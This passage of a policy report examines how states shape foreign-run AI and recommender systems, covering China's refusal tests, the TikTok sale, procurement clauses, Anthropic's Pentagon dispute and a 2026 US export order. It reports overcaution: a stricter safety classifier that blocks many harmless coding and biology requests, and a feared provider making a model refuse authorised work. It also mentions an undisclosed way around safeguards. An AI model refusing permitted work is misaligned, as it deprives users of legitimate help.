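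- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a filter that blocks every political question. The model has to answer many of them acceptably, and the surest way to get it to do so is to reward such answers in post-training. China's rules therefore affect a chatbot's objective, even though officials mainly check its output.

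Foreign providers face the same demands if they serve the mainland public. The Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Under the 2024 standard, companies building on someone else's model were also instructed to choose one that the authorities had registered, which pushes foreign firms towards Chinese partners. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China, as Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025. ByteDance doesn't offer TikTok in mainland China, where it runs a separate app called Douyin.

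A firm backed by China's internet regulator also holds 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary with licences to some of its core Chinese technology, and the stake comes with a board seat, according to the website Legis1. Most host countries have no such stake in the companies whose systems they use.

### How the United States forced a change at TikTok

American legislators targeted TikTok's ownership instead of regulating its feed. They feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, hand over personal data or alter what TikTok's 170 million American users saw. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the app unless ByteDance gave up control of its American business.

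Congress aimed the penalties at companies against which American courts could easily enforce them. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that app stores and hosting firms that kept TikTok running could face civil fines of up to $5,000 per user. For 170 million users, the maximum would be $850 billion. ByteDance might have ignored a fine on itself, but it couldn't deliver an app to most American phones without Apple and Google.

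To escape the ban, ByteDance needed a sale that the president judged to meet two conditions. The sale had to end a foreign adversary's control of the app, which in practice meant that ByteDance and other Chinese owners could keep less than 20 per cent. It also had to rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm.

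The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump delayed enforcement with five executive orders. The Justice Department told Apple in writing that it had not violated the law and gave up any claims against the company. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) called the reasoning behind such letters a radical theory of presidential power. The delay gave the White House time to negotiate a sale, but it also let the executive branch decide when companies faced a real threat of enforcement.

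The sale closed on 22 January 2026. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced that three managing investors would each hold 15 per cent: the American firms Oracle and Silver Lake, and MGX, an Emirati fund that also owns shares in OpenAI. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the limit, and other investors took the remaining 35.1 per cent. The seven directors include at least four Americans and Shou Chew, TikTok's global chief executive.

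Chew had told staff in an internal memo in December that ByteDance would be the joint venture's largest single shareholder and keep the full intellectual property rights to the algorithm, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. The joint venture uses the algorithm under licence. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* notes that TikTok's existing American companies kept the commercial side.

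| Task | Who does it under the deal |
|---|---|
| Owning the algorithm | ByteDance |
| Using it in the United States | Joint venture, under licence from ByteDance |
| Retraining, testing and updating it | Joint venture, on American users' data |
| Storing it | Oracle, in its American cloud |
| Inspecting the source code | Joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Deciding which content to remove | Joint venture |
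| Advertising, online shopping and links to the worldwide app | TikTok's existing American companies |

Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

### What retraining changes in TikTok's feed

The main safeguard against foreign manipulation is the promise to retrain the algorithm on American data. The simplified ranking formula shows why that may leave the objective unchanged. In the earlier case, where w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, the provocation scores 0.50 and the documentary 0.40. If retraining lowers the provocation's p(reply) from 0.20 to 0.12 because Americans are less likely to reply to it, its score falls to 2 × 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.34, and the documentary moves ahead. American users get a different feed, but a likely reply still counts twice as much as an equally likely long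 watch. To change the objective, somebody would have to change the weights or the behaviours that the system predicts.

The joint venture may have the power to do this, since its announcement includes updating the algorithm as well as retraining it. But Tech Policy Press' *Mandated TikTok Transparency Is Needed to Protect US Users* notes that the licence might forbid some changes. It also warns that a bias could be embedded too deeply for retraining on American data to remove.

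In a May 2026 letter, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep supplying and overseeing it. He also asked whether the licence covers ranking, content moderation and the selection of candidate videos, and whether the joint venture would retrain the core recommender or only parts of the system. The founding announcement did not give these details, which determine who chooses the objective.

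Choosing a different buyer could also have changed the objective. A group led by the businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion for TikTok's American assets and proposed an app that competed less for users' attention. The winning group paid $14 billion. These figures come from *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), a court filing by two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former TikTok employee, who are suing to challenge the deal. They say the White House refused to consider McCourt's bid.

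### Inspecting two billion lines of code

Source code review is supposed to catch anything ByteDance has hidden in the software. Markey cites an estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, not counting updates. A Justice Department official told a court in 2024 that even a completed review couldn't show that the platform would use its features for benign commercial purposes. An instruction to show fewer videos on a subject may look the same whether the motive is public health, advertising or censorship.

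Markey imagines ByteDance sending a harmful update labelled as an urgent security fix. The joint venture would have to choose between releasing it quickly to protect users and holding it back for a proper inspection. Reviewers also can't find everything by reading the code, because much of a recommender's behaviour comes from learned parameters. Testers would have to examine those parameters with experiments like those researchers run on language models.

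### What remains in dispute

Whether the licence breaks the 2024 law is still contested. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the licence probably exposes the new company to legal liability, given the ban on cooperation over the algorithm (FDD, 2026). Markey, who opposed the law, thinks the deal violates its spirit, if not its letter. However, the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and he approved this one.

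Tan, Reid and Doe also claim that the two businesses are still not separate in their daily work. Doe, the former employee, alleges that ByteDance staff still maintain the app and help the joint venture's inexperienced data scientists write searches of American users' data. According to the filing, Apple's and Google's app stores also listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the American app's publisher. Doe's claims are allegations, and the government told the plaintiffs that it would ask the court to dismiss the case. But TikTok itself argued in court in 2024 that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code, which makes a complete separation by January 2026 hard to believe.

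Government lawyers accepted the joint venture's independence for a narrower purpose, which was deciding whether Congress's 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices still applied. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded in July that it did not. It reasoned that "owned" in the statute means owning a controlling stake, and that ByteDance no longer counts as the app's developer because the joint venture is revising the most important component, the recommendation algorithm. It relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel for the facts. Techdirt derided the reading of "owned", but on 10 August Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, allowed TikTok on government devices again.

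The lawyers' argument about the developer depends on how deep the retraining goes, which is what Markey was trying to find out. The United States has changed who operates and moderates the American feed, but there is no public evidence that it has changed what the feed optimises for. It also had to leave the algorithm under Chinese ownership, partly because China's export rules gave Beijing a say in any transfer.

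### Writing control into a purchase

A government that buys an AI system can ask for conditions that it couldn't impose on a whole industry. Britain has mostly relied on something weaker. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, criticises its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia because they are not binding and give the government little recourse if a company acts against British interests. The brief also warns that foreign providers could restrict or modify AI systems in hospitals without warning. A contract can address this with five kinds of clause:

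- An acceptance test makes payment depend on the model's answers to agreed questions.
- Notice of changes obliges the provider to announce, perhaps 60 days ahead, any change to the model, its standing instructions or its filters.
- A fixed version keeps one dated model in service for an agreed period.
- Audit rights let the customer or an independent expert see the standing instructions, the filter rules and the records of what the system did.
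- Exit terms let the customer leave without penalty if a new version fails the test, take its prompts and records along, and keep the service until a replacement is ready.

The pass mark in an acceptance test has to allow for chance. Suppose a ministry accepts that 2 per cent of answers may depart from the curriculum and tests the model on 500 questions drawn at random. A model that exactly meets the standard will make 10 mistakes on average, but it will make more than 10 about four times in ten. If the ministry allows 15 mistakes, it will wrongly reject such a model only about one time in twenty. But a model that departs from the curriculum 4 per cent of the time, twice the permitted rate, will then pass about 15 per cent of the time. The ministry can make both errors less likely only by asking more questions.

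The notice and version clauses matter because a test result applies only to the version tested. After OpenAI's October revision of the Model Spec, for example, a contract that fixed the version until June would let Estonian pupils and teachers finish the school year with the tutor they started with. The ministry could test the new version in the spring and use its exit terms if the answers had become worse. But a fixed version keeps its known faults, so the contract should allow urgent safety repairs and require another test afterwards.

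These clauses mostly let a buyer check a model's answers. To set the model's objective, the buyer has to specify how the provider will rate answers when it fine-tunes a model for that buyer. For instance, an education ministry could require raters to prefer a useful hint to a complete solution, and ask to see a sample of their ratings. Providers may agree to this for a custom version, but they have little reason to let one ministry set the ratings for the model that everybody uses. A buyer also has to be able to switch providers for its threats to be credible, and EU rules lower the cost of switching cloud services.

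### The American rule on ideological neutrality

The US government sets requirements for the values of the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it excludes. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

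In December 2025, the White House's budget office instructed agencies to make compliance a term of their contracts. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable-use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, such as system prompts, descriptions of post-training and results of bias tests, but the president's order discourages demands for the model's weights. If a supplier fails to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

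The word "intentionally" makes the rule hard to enforce. Bladon and Bent had the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and still couldn't tell whether its preference for China was deliberate. An agency that has only documents is in a weaker position, although system prompts and rating instructions might reveal an obvious slant.

Unless a provider makes a separate version for the US government, schools abroad could also get a model that reflects the US government's judgment about what counts as neutral. Other governments could also copy the rule. A company that has already prepared these documents for American agencies would have trouble claiming to an Estonian ministry, for example, that it doesn't have them.

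### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The two later disagreed over permitted uses of Anthropic's model, Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

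Negotiations failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department around the same time.

The department had relied on two legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The department can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

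The dispute began over contract terms, but the appeals court was also concerned with how Anthropic trains the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. A provider that controls updates can make a model refuse work that the contract allows. Any government that depends on a foreign-operated system runs the same risk. Using a fixed version and running a new acceptance test after each update would reduce that risk.

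A smaller foreign buyer has much less leverage. The Department of War is one of the world's largest customers and part of Anthropic's home government, but it could not get the company to accept its terms. It could still shut the company out of defence work and turn to a competitor. If the Estonian government declared Claude a supply chain risk, American contractors would keep using it. Estonia could only decline to buy, and losing one school system would hardly affect a large provider's revenue.

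Small buyers usually ask for things that are easier for the provider to grant. Supporting a national curriculum or providing a dated model version doesn't require a company to give up a principle it has defended in court. Anthropic's resistance might reassure foreign governments that fear American pressure on its models. But one of the limits it defended, on domestic mass surveillance, protects people in the United States. A host country that wants the same protection for its own residents would have to negotiate it separately.

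### Which levers reach the objective

| Lever | Part of the system it can reach | What makes a provider comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure of criteria | Public description of the ranking | Fines |
| EU option without profiling | Objective, for users who choose it | Fines and private lawsuits |
| EU duty to reduce risks | Objective, indirectly, if no other remedy works | Fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
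| Chinese recommendation rules | Ranking, including what to promote | Inspection and suspension |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Output, and post-training through the tests | Refusal of permission to launch, or blocking |
| American TikTok law | Who operates the algorithm | Liability of app stores and hosting firms |
| Ordinary purchasing clauses | Output and timing of changes | Payment and the option to leave |
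| Contract for custom post-training | Objective of that customer's version | Payment and the option to leave |

The measures with the deepest reach come from the EU, China and the United States, which between them have well over two billion inhabitants. A provider deciding whether to comply with a national law has to compare two amounts:

yearly profit from the country > yearly cost of a version that complies

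Suppose a separately tuned recommender costs $20 million a year to maintain and the platform earns a yearly profit of $5 per user. The platform would need 4 million users to break even. Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people, so the platform would lose money on an Estonian version even if everyone there used it. The EU has about 450 million people, so the same version would cost very little per user. The platform will also consider whether complying in one country would encourage others to make similar demands, which would make it more expensive to comply with a small country's demand.

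A company may withdraw a service rather than comply with a law, even in a medium-sized country. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, which has about 40 million people, to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A country's power depends on which companies are based there as well as on its population. The United States could act against TikTok partly because Apple and Google are American, and no other host country can threaten both companies' app stores so directly.

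Small countries can gain some of this power by legislating together. Estonia alone could not put enough pressure on TikTok, but as a member of the EU it can join in threatening TikTok's owner, ByteDance, with fines of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In return, Estonia has to agree with 26 other governments on what to demand.

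## When access can be withdrawn

Laws, contracts and standing instructions can influence a foreign-operated system only while the host country can use it. Suppose the Estonian ministry has spent a year on its tutor, writing instructions, testing the answers and paying for fine-tuning on its teachers' examples. If the provider switches the model off, the ministry keeps its instructions and test questions but loses the fine-tuned parameters, which are on the provider's servers. It can give the same instructions to another company's model, but that model will interpret them differently, so the ministry will have to start testing again.

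A contract offers little protection if the provider's home government orders a shutdown, because the company has to obey the law at home even if that means cutting off a customer abroad. The US government gave such an order in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos before the order, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026).

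On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Even the company's own foreign employees lost access, as Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. They feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer.

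Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The company agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and institutions according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Canadian engineer at one of these firms could therefore use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government, which had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, could not. Rieger (2026),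 in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reports that Canadians took the cut-off as a warning about relying on American technology.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### A doubtful legal power that worked anyway

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information sent abroad. A person in Tallinn who uses Claude receives answers, but the model stays on Anthropic's or its partners' servers. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that these controls have not usually applied to foreigners using American software remotely. The law firm Mayer Brown also points to three US Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry had taken to mean that remote access was not controlled. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls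 to such access.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order. But doubts about the order's legality didn't protect foreign users at the time, because Anthropic was threatened with criminal and civil penalties and complied immediately. The dispute was over in less than three weeks. A school or hospital abroad can't wait for an American court to decide whether its supplier should have obeyed.

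The department also acted by writing to one company, so it didn't have to publish a general rule first. HSF Kramer expects more letters of this kind and warns that they make the requirements likely to change suddenly. A host country that studies American export law may therefore get little warning of the next order.

### How the safeguards changed for everyone

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the US government to train the classifier. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

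Anthropic didn't announce a separate American version, so an Estonian programmer got a stricter filter after a dispute that didn't involve Estonia. The public record doesn't show that officials specified the filter's design, but they lifted the controls only after Anthropic responded to their concern. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter ending the restrictions, quote Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had acted "in close coordination with the US government".

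A stricter filter can block many harmless requests even if its error rate is small. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99 of them while blocking 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will block nearly 20,000 harmless requests, or about 200 for each harmful one it catches. Another government might accept that, or prefer a filter that blocks only 1 per cent of harmless requests and misses a few more harmful ones, but the host countries didn't get to make that choice for Fable 5.

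The announced changes concerned security, and nothing in them suggests that Fable 5 began to answer questions about history or politics differently. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick publicly said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, but in this dispute the word probably referred to security. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the returned model also refused basic biology questions. Fable 5 had restricted biology since its launch, so the negotiations may not have caused the refusals.

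Tests of the first model do not show how the second will answer. If a ministry accepted Fable 5 after checking its answers, some of its users will now get answers from Opus 4.8, which may handle a disputed subject differently. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check such automatic substitutions in their own systems too.

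Some of the terms for restoring access apply to models Anthropic has not yet built. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised to give US officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards so they could test both before a broad release.

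President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review of this kind, lasting up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that a company can safely refuse the review when the government may respond with export controls. In late June OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. American officials can therefore ask for changes before most other governments have seen a model.

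HSF Kramer also noted that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. If a provider can identify foreigners reliably, a future order could cut off only them, and there would probably be less pressure within the United States to reverse it.

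### How other governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Union took its case to the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. The EU had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and received an offer in early June, but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

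European officials mostly argued that they were partners and shouldn't be treated as a threat. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). At a lunch during that week's G7 summit in France, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

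The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to advanced American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed American recognition that such models can be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). Such a scheme would help France more than Kenya, which attended the summit as a guest. Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

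The French AI and Digital Council, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), described the shutdown as a "kill switch", meaning the power to disable a service remotely. It also cited the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. A government can thus use dependence on its companies' services against one person as well as a whole country.

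Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the June order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or another ally. The evidence on motive supports him, since the order applied to all foreign nationals and the government dropped it after Anthropic addressed the security concern. But allies lost access as quickly as anyone else, and a ministry deciding whether to rely on an American model has to plan for an order's effect as well as its motive.

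Restoring access for foreign governments took longer than restoring Fable 5 for the public. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was about three months after the original offer.

Britain had trouble keeping its access to models for testing. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A month later the Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped a request that American developers withhold new models from the institute until release, according to The Straits Times's *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request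 may explain Anthropic's refusal, but neither report confirms this.

### When the provider decides

Providers also withdraw for their own reasons. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project meant to serve Britain's ambitions for sovereign AI, and stepped back from a project in Norway. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company may be scaling back its infrastructure plans or trying to show financial discipline before going public. British users could still use ChatGPT, but a government that had planned to run a customised model in such a data centre would have to find another place for it, possibly on another company's terms.

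An earlier OpenAI decision affected a model's manner more directly. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's warmer style, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A school that had chosen a tutor for the way it encouraged pupils could lose that quality in the same way, even if the company, product and price stayed the same.

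Contract clauses that require notice or a fixed model version are more useful against a provider's own decisions than against government orders, because without an order the provider is free to keep a model running. A customer can also ask for compensation, though the cost of switching providers weakens its bargaining position.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models and AI agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order in June covered such remote access.

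Suppose a ministry in Jakarta uses a Chinese company's closed model over the internet. The draft would not restrict that service. But the company might need a licence from Beijing to install the same model in an Indonesian data centre, where nobody in China could switch it off. The draft could therefore make it harder for host countries to get the arrangement that would best protect them from a remote shutdown.

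The draft treats open-weight models more leniently. It exempts technology that is already public, which should include the Qwen models that foreign developers have downloaded, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But foreign developers' access to new Qwen models, which they expect every few months, would depend on how Beijing applied the simplified procedure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

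### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

American cloud companies, which rent computing to customers, market several products to foreign governments as protection against these risks. Meinhardt and colleagues sort these "sovereign" clouds by who operates them and how isolated they are from the company's worldwide network. The table assumes that the AI model runs inside the cloud.

| Kind of cloud | Who can read the data | Who can stop the service | Who can change the model |
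|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the foreign provider, with technical controls | Customer, and the provider where the controls allow it | Provider, including on its home government's orders | Provider |
| Run by a local partner on foreign technology | Customer, and the partner's administrators where the controls allow it | Partner directly; foreign supplier over time, by withholding updates | Foreign supplier writes new versions; partner controls installation |
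| Disconnected from the provider's network | Customer and the local staff who run the site | Whoever runs the site | Customer decides whether to install the supplier's new versions |

When the foreign provider runs the cloud, the technical controls mostly protect data. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke its access to them, which makes the stored data unreadable to the company. But a language model can't do much with encrypted text, so a pupil's question has to be decrypted before the model can answer it. For this step, providers offer "confidential computing", which processes the text in a protected part of the chip.

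The provider can still turn the service off. Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the companies remain subject to American law. A lawsuit might also come too late if a company had 90 minutes to comply with the order.

Having a local company run a cloud service changes who receives a foreign government's orders. In France, the defence and technology group Thales holds a majority of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT companies, runs one built on Microsoft's. Both aim to meet France's strictest standard for cloud security. If a French hospital kept its records with S3NS, an American authority could not simply order Google's staff to hand them over, because French staff would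 control access.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these two kinds. AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, but staff living in the EU run it separately from the company's other systems. Meinhardt and colleagues think it offers narrower legal protection than a cloud owned by a local partner.

The partner still needs the American company's software and repairs. An export order could stop new versions and security fixes, and the service would become less safe and less useful over months rather than failing at once. The model's location also matters to a buyer. If the local cloud stores the documents but forwards each question to a model in the provider's own data centre, the provider can still cut off the answers. The French AI and Digital Council also warns that hosting on French soil would not prevent a shutdown of American services.

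A disconnected cloud gives the best protection against a sudden cutoff. The equipment is on the customer's premises or in another secure building, and local staff with security clearance run it. Governments use such systems mainly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. AWS has built one for British intelligence agencies, and the Malaysian company DNeX operates one based on Google's technology. Some of these systems may not be fully disconnected, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a remote shutdown.

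Disconnection also stops automatic updates. Suppose a provider releases a new model every three months, and local staff need two months to inspect, test and install each one. The version in use will be between two and five months old, and a known security flaw may remain unfixed for two months while staff check the repair. If the provider's home government then forbids further exports, the installed model will keep working but become increasingly outdated. The same will happen to a downloaded open-weight model if its developer stops publishing new versions.

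The delay has an advantage for a government that cares about values, because a revised behaviour specification or a stricter filter cannot reach a disconnected model until the customer installs it. The model also keeps its old faults, as it would under a contract that fixes the version. The customer still cannot retrain a closed model unless the supplier has agreed to provide the tools.

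## How dependence becomes lock-in

A country depends on a foreign provider when it would struggle without the service. It is locked in when leaving would be so expensive or disruptive that it stays even if the provider serves it badly. The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users in one evening, but lock-in usually builds over years, through decisions that seem too small to need a minister's approval. For example, a school connects the tutor to its timetable, a college trains teachers to use it, and an exam board starts to assume that every pupil has it.

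### Four sources of lock-in

Technical integration makes leaving expensive because other software has to change along with the model. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review that draws on 72 works, reports that a public service leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite applications for a different programming interface, transfer large datasets, replace the services that check users' identities, and rebuild anything it fine-tuned. When it changes language models, it also has to retest its standing instructions.

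A customer will find it hard to leave a provider if only that provider can find or interpret the customer's data. For example, a tutor might rate each pupil's grasp of fractions on the provider's own scale. The ministry could export the ratings, but a new tutor wouldn't know what a 7 meant. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 complaint by the privacy group noyb about Microsoft's services for schools. Noyb alleged that Microsoft made a local school responsible for answering requests for data, although the school couldn't see how Microsoft handled that data. A school in that position would also struggle to list what it needs to move to another provider.

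Staff skills can be specific to one supplier too. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India as part of its sovereign AI programme. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is openly available, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, an institution with 1,000 chips would pay $4.5 million a year, and its engineers would have to learn other tools before it could stop paying. Teachers are less tied to a supplier because they use chatbots in ordinary language, but they still learn where a particular AI tutor tends to go wrong and would have to relearn this with a new one.

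Institutions also adapt to a system's defaults. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) describes this happening with older business software from companies such as SAP and Oracle, whose customers build their working processes around the supplier's. Replacing the software then means reorganising the work, which in a school system includes deciding what counts as a good answer.

### How defaults can fix values

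Adaptation to defaults can outlast the supplier. Take the death penalty, which EU law bans but which an American tutor may treat as an open moral question. A ministry could come to treat it as open too, without deciding to:

1. The tutor gives pupils arguments for and against the death penalty.
2. Teachers get used to these answers, set essays that ask for both sides and write marking guides to match.
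3. When the ministry looks for a new tutor, it uses the marking guides and some of the old tutor's best answers as its test.
4. A rival tutor that treats the death penalty as a settled question of human rights fails the test.

The ministry might then pay a different company to imitate the old tutor. Parliament could have chosen the two-sided answer, and many teachers would defend it, but nobody chose it. The provider's default became the ministry's standard because people had built other things on it.

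The evidence that dependence becomes lock-in is mostly indirect. People often keep defaults. When American employers began automatically enrolling new staff in retirement savings plans, many kept the default contribution rate, although few earlier employees had chosen it. Ministries may behave differently from individual savers, partly because a curriculum has more people to defend it than a contribution rate does.

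Evidence about governments is harder to get. Tran found that indicators published by the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank largely fail to measure whether exit is feasible. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) adds that the details of governments' contracts for language models are often confidential. School programmes are also too new to show effects that might take a decade; Estonia, for example, announced its own only in 2025. A ministry could start collecting evidence now by asking a group of teachers to write marking guides before they have used the tutor, and again every few years. The worry would be justified if their guides drifted towards the tutor's defaults while those of teachers without the tutor did not.

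### When a ministry stays with a worse system

An invented example shows how lock-in gives a provider room to ignore its customer. A ministry has found a rival system that suits its wishes better, and it values the improvement at €4 million a year. It plans five years ahead and discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a year, so the improvement is worth:

4/1.05 + 4/1.05² + 4/1.05³ + 4/1.05⁴ + 4/1.05⁵ ≈ €17.3 million

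Switching costs the ministry €5 million, plus €1 million for each service it has connected to the current system. The ministry should switch if the total is below €17.3 million. The last column shows how large the current system's yearly disadvantage would have to be to make switching worthwhile.

| Connected services | Cost of switching | Decision | Yearly disadvantage that would justify leaving |
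|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €15 million | Switch | €3.5 million |
| 12 | €17 million | Switch | €3.9 million |
| 13 | €18 million | Stay | €4.2 million |
| 20 | €25 million | Stay | €5.8 million |

With 20 services, the provider's departures from the ministry's wishes can cost the ministry up to about €5.8 million a year before it leaves. The thirteenth service adds only €1 million to the cost of switching, but that is enough to change the ministry's decision from leaving to staying. The official who approves that service probably has no reason to think about leaving.

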